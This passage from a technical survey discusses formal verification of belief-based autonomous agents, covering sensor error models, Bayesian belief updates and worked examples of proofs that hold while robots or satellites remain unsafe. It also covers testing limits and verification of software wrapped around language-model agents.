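1. **Observe:** Lₐ(altₐ := ∗; ?(altₐ − alt < ε)). The pilot forgets the old altitude and considers every reading that the error limit allows.
2. **Decide:** descend if Bₐ(altₐ − T − ε > 0), and climb if Pₐ(altₐ − T − ε ≤ 0).
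3. **Fly:** change altitude at the chosen speed for at most T seconds.

Martins and colleagues prove that an aeroplane that starts above the ground stays above it, however many rounds follow. Climbing is safe. If the pilot descends, it believes from the observation stage that alt > altₐ − ε, and it must also believe that altₐ > T + ε to choose descent. Together these give Bₐ(alt > T). Whether alt > T holds depends only on the true altitude, which is the same in all of the pilot's possible worlds, so the belief implies that alt > T is actually true. Descending for T seconds lowers the aeroplane by at most T, so it stays above the ground.

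The theorem is correct, but the pilot in this model never descends. The error limit applies only to readings that are too high, so the pilot also considers every lower reading to be possible, including some far below the ground. The pilot descends only if all possible readings are above T + ε, which never happens. The proof for the descending case is therefore vacuous.

Elsewhere in the paper, Martins and colleagues give a sensor whose error is limited in both directions, (altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε². That limit fixes the problem, and the proof still works. For example, if T is one second and ε is 200 feet, the pilot considers readings from 200 feet below the true altitude to 200 feet above it. All of these readings exceed 1,200 feet only if the true altitude is above 1,400 feet, and after descending for one second, the aeroplane is still above 400 feet.

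Using d4L takes more work than adding one premise to a belief-based proof. Someone has to write the controller, the observations and the physics in the logic, and then build a proof using the logic's rules. The controller is a short model written by hand, while AJPF runs the agent's own program. The logic does not allow beliefs about beliefs, and agents cannot learn continuous motion or repeated processes.

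The proof also needs a definite error limit. If a speed sensor fails as it did on flight 447, the error exceeds that limit and the theorem no longer applies. Martins and colleagues suggest that safety might then depend on very conservative actions, such as stopping a car or flying straight and level.

They acknowledge that ordinary differential dynamic logic can handle their example if the modeller treats the reading as one more variable. But the modeller then has to translate each belief into arithmetic, subtracting the possible error to test what the pilot believes and adding it to test what the pilot considers possible. The translation also fails for claims that some execution succeeds, because a belief should still hold for every reading the pilot considers possible.

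### Beliefs as probability distributions

An error limit doesn't distinguish between readings within it, but repeated measurements can show which values are likely. *Bayesian Hybrid Automata* (Kröger and Fränzle, 2022) models this accumulation of evidence. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches a parked car that may stick out into its lane. Oncoming traffic prevents the self-driving car from swerving, so it must pass or stop. It measures the parked car's position once per time step, with a normally distributed error.

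They first tried three conventional models, and none gave a realistic verdict:

| Treatment of measurement error | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | The car always makes the right choice |
| Assume the worst error within a limit and add a safety margin | With a big enough margin the car is safe, but it may never pass when there is only just enough room |
| Draw a random error each time and judge each measurement separately | The car eventually passes if there is room, but if there isn't, it almost certainly collides eventually |

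The collision occurs because each new measurement has the same chance of misleading the car into moving forward a little, and given enough time, these small moves add up.

A Kalman filter solves this by combining the measurements. It stores an estimate and its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each new measurement adds its precision to the stored precision, and the new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the measurement, weighted by precision. The car moves only if this estimate gives a probability of at least 0.9 that there is enough room.

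For example, if one measurement has a standard deviation of 3 units, the car needs a margin of about 3.8 units after one measurement, 1.7 after five and 0.4 after a hundred. Kröger and Fränzle simulated a case with 1.775 units of room. With these figures, the average estimate would justify passing after about five measurements.

They ran 3,000 simulations of each case. With the filter, the car passed sooner and more smoothly when there was room. When the way was blocked, it almost always stopped permanently, and the probability of a collision remained very small throughout the simulated period. These results come from sampling, so they don't prove anything about every run. The 0.9 threshold applies to each decision to move. It is not the probability of avoiding a collision, since the car has to make many wrong decisions before it reaches the obstacle.

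A conventional automaton can include this filter, because the estimate and its precision are just two numbers. This no longer works if the observed car or ship makes its own decisions. In another example, two ships meet in a narrow channel. The first turns towards one shore or the other, depending on its position, and the second has to turn the opposite way without communicating with it. The second ship's estimate has to split into one part for each possible turn, and each part then moves differently.

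A Bayesian hybrid automaton handles this with three components. One describes the first ship's actual position and manoeuvres. Another turns noisy measurements into a probability distribution over the first ship's possible positions and manoeuvres. The third controls the second ship using only this distribution. The second ship turns if the distribution assigns a probability of at least 80% to one direction for the first ship, and otherwise makes an emergency stop. If a single measurement placed the first ship 0.5 units to the right of centre, with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it was on the right would be about 69%, so the second ship would stop.

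Belief in this sense violates the K axiom. If the ship is 80% confident of each of two independent facts, its confidence in each passes the threshold, but it is only 64% confident that both are true, which is below the threshold. A programmer who combines such beliefs as if they were certain could approve an action that fails the threshold.

The main drawback is that the distribution becomes part of the system's state, and in the worst case its number of parts grows exponentially with the number of steps. Merging parts that belong to the same manoeuvre helps only if the result has a compact description. Kröger and Fränzle knew of no comprehensive tool that could explore such models exhaustively, and they were beginning to develop simulation and statistical checking instead. They had also restricted the observed ship to simple motion and assumed that it did not watch the other ship.

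### Sensor error rates

If an agent needs only yes-or-no beliefs, the probabilities are easier to handle. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to update an agent's confidence in a statement after each observation. Let p be the probability of an obstacle before the observation, d the probability that the sensor reports an obstacle that is there, and f the probability of a false alarm. After a report of "clear", the probability of an obstacle is

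p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose there is an obstacle 10% of the time, and the sensor detects 98% of obstacles and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After one "clear" report, the probability of an obstacle falls to about 1 in 430. If the errors are independent, a second "clear" report reduces it to about 1 in 20,000. But if the sensor misses an obstacle because it cannot detect glass, it will miss it again, and the second report lowers the probability very little.

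The program's plans also affect the risk. Suppose a robot is three short moves from a wall and takes a reading before each move, with an independent 2% chance of missing the wall each time. If it stops permanently after the first report of an obstacle, it hits the wall only if all three readings are wrong, which has a probability of 8 in a million. If it keeps taking readings and moves whenever the latest one is clear, it will almost certainly hit the wall eventually, because it needs only three wrong readings in total. This takes 150 readings on average. Both programs satisfy the rule that the robot starts each move only when it does not believe there is an obstacle.

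A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate these risks for larger systems if the model includes both the wall and the agent's belief about it. The result is then about actual collisions, whereas the probabilistic theorem that Dennis and colleagues hoped for would be about only the agent's beliefs.

These models need error rates, which Păsăreanu and co-authors measured for a neural network that helps guide an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Analysing the camera and network directly would have been very difficult, so they replaced both with a table of how often the network gave each answer for each true position in a set of test images. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole system, and calculated confidence intervals because the frequencies came from a limited sample.

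The intervals matter because small differences in an error rate can become large differences in risk. If a network misses 20 obstacles in 1,000 test images, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%. For the robot that stops permanently, this means a collision probability between 1 and 27 in a million. A confidence interval does not account for test images that differ from the real taxiway, such as images taken only in dry weather. The table also does not show whether errors in successive images tend to occur together. If they do, the risk in the wall example could rise from 8 in a million to as much as 2%.

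## How a proof can hold while the agent is unsafe

Error rates describe sensors that sometimes give wrong reports. But an agent can satisfy its belief-based properties and still be dangerous even if every sensor works. The fault may lie in how the program forms its beliefs, in the list of inputs, in the timing, or in a change made after the proof.

### Beliefs that the program writes itself

The search robot records a square as its position before it drives there, and one version of the lifting robot takes having moved some rubble to mean that the human is free. With both shortcuts, the robots can leave someone buried.

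Suppose the searcher's wheels slip, so that it records its position as (0,0) when it is actually in (0,1). Its sensor correctly detects a human there but reports only that someone is present, so the program works out the human's position from the searcher's recorded position and sends (0,0) to the lifter. The lifter drives to (0,0), moves some rubble and adds the belief "free", although the human is still under the rubble in (0,1). The properties that Dennis and colleagues proved of the two robots hold on this run, because the searcher sends a message after finding a human, and the lifter receives it and comes to believe that the human is free.

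The lifter also shows that choosing the program with the stronger theorem can mean choosing the careless one. The version that jumps to a conclusion passes the check that, after receiving a message, it eventually believes the human is free. The version that keeps lifting until its sensors report a clear area fails this check, because that report may never come.

Dennis and colleagues expect that verifying a more complex example, with events during the robot's movement, would have exposed the problem with the robot's position. That depends on whether the verification environment supplies percepts about the position, because otherwise nothing would contradict the recorded one. If it does, the program could end up with two positions at once, and a check could detect the contradiction.

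A practical remedy is to check whether each belief that the plans add records what the program has done or describes the world. A program can safely write "heading for (0,0)" or "rubble moved", but "at (0,0)" and "free" should come from sensors. If the program needs a provisional belief about the world, a sensor should be able to overrule it. For example, after switching fuel lines, the satellite's software waits for the change to take effect and then records that the thruster is no longer broken. If the fuel pressure is still low, the next thruster reading restores the belief that the thruster is broken.

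### Predicates with the wrong meaning

The cruise control accelerates only if it believes "safe", and Dennis and colleagues assume that another component calculates this correctly. If a programmer reversed the comparison in that calculation, "safe" would be true exactly when the gap was too small. The agent would then accelerate towards the car in front, and □(A accelerate ⇒ B safe) would still hold. The verification environment supplies and withdraws "safe" without regard to distance, so the proof does not depend on what "safe" means.

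A poor definition is harder to notice than a reversed comparison, which testing would soon reveal. The satellite's software uses fuel pressure to judge whether a thruster is broken, but a thruster with a blocked nozzle might keep normal pressure and produce no thrust. The code would do what its programmer specified, and the agent would keep relying on a useless thruster.

*Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) distinguishes verification, which checks whether software meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the user's requirements. The blocked nozzle case is a failure of validation, so further proofs about the agent's program would not reveal it.

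Winikoff's own example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid and takes it to bins. Its goal is to hold no rubbish and to have a view of the grid in which every square is clean. The goal therefore refers to the robot's view, not to the rubbish that is actually there. Winikoff proves informally that the robot reaches this goal, using the measure

M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ),

where h is the amount of rubbish the robot holds and w(ℓ) is the amount it has recorded for square ℓ. An unexplored square counts as one unit more than the largest amount in any square. The proof then considers each action:

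- Sensing an unexplored square lowers M, because the recorded amount is smaller than the placeholder.
- Picking up t units lowers the sum by t and raises h/2 by t/2, so M falls by t/2.
- Dropping rubbish in a bin lowers h.
- Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row.

M therefore eventually reaches 0, which means the robot has achieved its goal. But if someone drops litter in a square the robot has already cleaned, M does not change, and the robot stops in a dirty room with its goal achieved.

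Developers can write a specification for the code that computes a predicate and check that code separately. The code is often short enough for a tool such as Dafny, which Benjumea and colleagues used alongside AJPF. Dafny uses an automatic solver to prove that a program meets its specification on every possible execution. It could detect the reversed comparison if the specification gave the right formula. Finding the blocked nozzle problem requires an engineer who knows how thrusters fail, or a physical test in which someone blocks a nozzle.

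### Inputs missing from the list

In the satellite check that covered repairs, only thruster x could fail, and the researchers say the result obviously holds only if y and z keep working. If y fails while the agent is repairing x, the satellite may drift out of formation without contradicting the theorem. Summarising the result as "the satellite recovers from thruster faults" would omit this restriction.

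The study also excluded unknown agents and corrupted messages. According to the paper's description of the code, once a satellite has adopted a position, it accepts no other. An outsider who sent "left" before the leader sent "middle" could therefore make the satellite ignore its leader and fly towards a place meant for another satellite. The two checks of a follower would not have revealed this, because their environment supplied no messages about positions.

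A filter can block unexpected messages by rejecting anything not on the list before it reaches the agent. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, recommends a similar precaution for agents built around generative models, in which components exchange messages in a fixed format and the receiver either accepts a valid command or returns an error. Developers then no longer have to predict every message that might arrive, because the software enforces the list. To stop the outsider, the filter must also check who sent the message, since "left" is a valid position and would otherwise be accepted.

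A filter does not help with the thrusters, because hiding the report that y has failed would not repair it. For events like this, the developers have to either include the input in the check or state that they assume it will not occur.

### Changes between perception and action

A robot sees a clear doorway, stores "clear" and drives through half a second later. This satisfies □(A drive ⇒ B clear), even if someone has stepped into the doorway in the meantime. If the robot was already moving at 2 m/s when the camera took the picture, it has also travelled a metre in that half second.

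The satellite check leaves out some changes of this kind, because its inputs change only when the agent acts. If a thruster breaks while the real agent is choosing between plans, the report of the failure may arrive between two steps of the agent's reasoning. In the check, the report can arrive only when the agent next acts, so a program that mishandles a report arriving mid-reasoning could pass.

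Developers can let the inputs change in every reasoning cycle, as they did for the search robot, although this creates more cases to explore. The program can also test the belief again immediately before an important action. Neither measure covers a change that the sensor has not yet reported. To cover such changes, developers need a premise about how much the world can change within a given time, as in the cruise-control formula, and the program should discard beliefs older than that time.

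Winikoff's rubbish robot shows that outdated beliefs can also stop an agent from making progress. With the printed program, a robot can get stuck if several robots work without taking notice of each other, which Winikoff suggests is the simplest way to use more than one. Suppose a full robot leaves two units of rubbish behind while it goes to a bin, and another robot removes them. When the first robot returns, its view still shows two units there, so it tries to pick them up and collects nothing. The program reduces the recorded amount only by what the robot has picked up, so the record still shows two units and the robot keeps trying forever. The proof relies on every attempt to pick up rubbish lowering M, which is true only while the robot's view matches what is in the square.

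Simulation can reveal such problems if it represents the timing well enough. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should simulate the same agent program they will deploy, so that they don't have to keep a separate simulator version consistent with it. The prototype connects a BDI language to a general-purpose simulator and lets developers choose how finely to divide the reasoning cycle. If sensing, deliberating and acting form one simulated event, the simulated world cannot change between sensing and acting. Dividing the cycle into smaller events allows such changes. The researchers tried different divisions on a group of simulated drones and warn that the choice can lead to misleading results.

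### New plans and learning

Even a small change to a program can invalidate a proof. To make the rubbish robot more efficient, Winikoff suggests letting it collect rubbish until it is full, which means replacing the condition "holds nothing" with "is not full" in two plans. The original proof relied on the robot never moving twice in a row. After the change, a half-full robot that reaches a square with rubbish may pick it up or go to a bin. At the bin, it may empty itself or go back for more rubbish. If the interpreter can choose any applicable plan, the robot could travel back and forth forever without picking up or dropping anything. This does not happen if the interpreter always takes the first applicable plan in the printed order.

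Developers therefore cannot check a new plan by itself, because its effect depends on the other plans and on how the interpreter chooses between them. What they have to check again depends on the change:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A plan, a guard or the order of the plans | Every property of that agent |
| A new percept or message | The list of inputs, then every property of the agents that can receive it |
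| The sensor or threshold behind an existing belief | The evidence that the belief is accurate |
| The effect of an existing action | The premises about that action and the plans that rely on it |
| The interpreter | Every property of every agent that uses it |

If a changed agent still satisfies its old properties, any proof that combined them with other agents' properties remains valid. But checking a single satellite property took more than an hour, which may be too long for an agent that learns a new plan during an emergency.

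*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes an architecture for agents whose abilities change over time. The agent keeps a description of each action's preconditions and expected results. If an action repeatedly fails to produce these results, the agent first marks it as suspect and then stops using it. A planner repairs the affected plans, using either a replacement from the existing actions or a new description produced by a learning algorithm. AJPF can then verify the repaired plans before the agent uses them. For example, a Mars rover that finds its usual route blocked could take a longer one and update the time and energy it expects to need.

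Stringer and colleagues assume that an agent must be verified again after its plans change. They suggest that the whole system may not need to be re-verified if a new action achieves all or part of what the old one did, but they leave the exact conditions to future research. A partial replacement could be risky. For example, if the old action left a rover stationary and the new one leaves it rolling slowly, a later plan that extends the rover's arm may no longer be safe.

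The proposal also assumes that every report the system receives is correct, so verifying a repaired plan would not protect the rover from false beliefs. The researchers add that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms at the time. Where learning from failure is unsafe, as with autonomous drones, they recommend a controlled stop instead of trying to recover.

Dennis and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an agent might use verification in its own reasoning to check whether a new plan violates its safety constraints. They also wanted guarantees that hold whatever plans an agent learns. Benjumea and colleagues built a separate stopping agent that offers something similar for a single rule, because developers can replace the navigation software without changing the stopping agent's program.

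A rule of stopping for obstacles within 5 cm can become inadequate when the navigation software changes. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 cm to stop from 0.3 m/s, but 18 cm from 0.6 m/s. If new software doubled the robot's speed to 0.6 m/s, the proof about the stopping agent would still be correct, but the robot would hit the obstacle.

### Agents without readable beliefs

All of these remedies work only if developers can look up what the agent believes. Agents built around language models often store information about the world as text. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, say that this text is easy to map onto a belief base. Nowaczyk similarly compares beliefs to an agent's memory, and intentions to its active plans and its calls to other software.

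These comparisons are useful for design, but they don't show that an agent's beliefs constrain its actions, which a belief-based proof requires. In the agent language Gwendolen, the interpreter tests a plan's guard against the same beliefs that the model checker AJPF inspects, so the agent cannot select a plan guarded by "clear" unless it believes "clear". A language model's output depends on its notes, the rest of its prompt and its training, so it could issue a command to drive even if its notes record an obstacle ahead.

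The belief-based method still applies if a learned component only supplies the agent's beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend having a BDI agent make the main decisions and restricting machine learning to narrow functions such as classifying images. A wrong classification then becomes a false belief, and developers can measure how often that happens. A language model could have the same role if its output were limited to a fixed list of statements.

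If the learned component writes plans for a BDI interpreter, each plan changes the program and needs the checking that any such change requires. If it chooses the actions itself, developers can instead verify a conventional program that approves or blocks each action. Nowaczyk gives the example of an agent that manages a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a generative model may propose reducing its power. Other software checks the command and simulates the risk, and a supervisor allows the reduction only if the predicted risk exceeds a limit. Developers could try to prove that the supervisor never approves the command without a stored risk estimate above the limit. This belief-based property of the supervisor would hold whatever the generative model proposed.

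Two proposals from 2026 also concentrate on the software around the model. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states that formal methods "will not verify open-ended model reasoning" but can verify the control software around it. The properties it proposes to verify include that nothing runs without authorisation and that repeated attempts eventually stop. *VReAct* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ordinary code checks the work of a language-model agent. In the proposed design, the agent returns either an answer that named checks have accepted or a refusal that identifies the failed check and the evidence. The pilot covered short tasks of one type, with models of one capability level. An accepted answer can still be wrong if the checks are flawed, much as the belief "safe" can be wrong if the calculation behind it is flawed.

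Neither VReAct's objectives nor the properties proposed for AOS include a proof about what a language model believes. Benjumea and colleagues verified an agent with AJPF in 2025, but it was a BDI agent with explicit beliefs. To prove a belief-based property of a language model, researchers would first need a definition of belief that is reliably connected to what the model does.

Ricci and co-authors observe that developers of agents based on machine learning increasingly treat concepts such as beliefs and intentions as unnecessary. Agiollo and Omicini cite this observation and argue that the trend weakens the engineering of intelligent systems. Dropping these concepts also makes belief-based verification impossible, because the belief operator B then has nothing to refer to.

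### What testing can add

Winikoff concluded in 2010 that verification approaches on their own are "too narrowly focussed". He accepted that formal methods have a role, but wanted to combine proof with testing. One of his complaints was that researchers had verified only toy programs, such as a six-line program with three agents. The satellite study later partly addressed this complaint by checking software written for another project.

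His case study illustrates two further reasons for testing. He gave the robot's program in AgentSpeak, but ran his experiments with a version in Lua, a general-purpose language. A proof about the first version applies to the second only if the two behave alike. He ran the Lua version from random layouts and checked for errors such as infinite loops. He also measured how far the robot travelled, which the proof does not cover, since a robot that takes unnecessarily long routes still achieves its goal.

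Testing every possible path through a BDI program is usually infeasible. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield found that failure handling increases the number of possible behaviours far more than they had expected. For example, suppose a goal has two plans of two actions each. Without failure handling, the agent picks one plan, which either succeeds or fails at its first or second action, so there are six possible runs. If the agent tries the other plan after a failure, there are 14. The numbers multiply when plans contain subgoals with plans of their own.

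Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, compares this with a weaker standard, under which the tests only have to cover every branch of the program. The table gives the number of tests for four BDI programs. The last column gives the most that a conventional program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements handle exceptions.

| Goals / plans / actions | Every path | Every branch | Every branch, conventional program |
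|---|---|---|---|
| 21 / 42 / 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 | 122 |
| 91 / 273 / 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 259 / 518 / 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 157 / 471 / 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

At a million tests per second, covering every path of the smallest program would take more than nine months. Covering every branch is feasible, though the BDI program needs more tests than the conventional one in three of the four cases. But Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimal requirement, and notes arguments for testing every path when a program's behaviour depends on its history, as an agent's does.

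Branch coverage would also have been a poor way to find the satellite's errors. The program lacked plans for certain sequences of events, and tests can cover every existing branch without revealing that a plan is missing. Model checking found these gaps, and it repeats much less work than testing every path because it does not explore the same state twice.

Dennis and colleagues still considered it important to test the whole satellite system separately. Such tests can target the proof's assumptions. For a robot that relies on the belief "clear", a tester could put a glass door in its path, delay the camera's reports, or step into the doorway just after the robot has looked.
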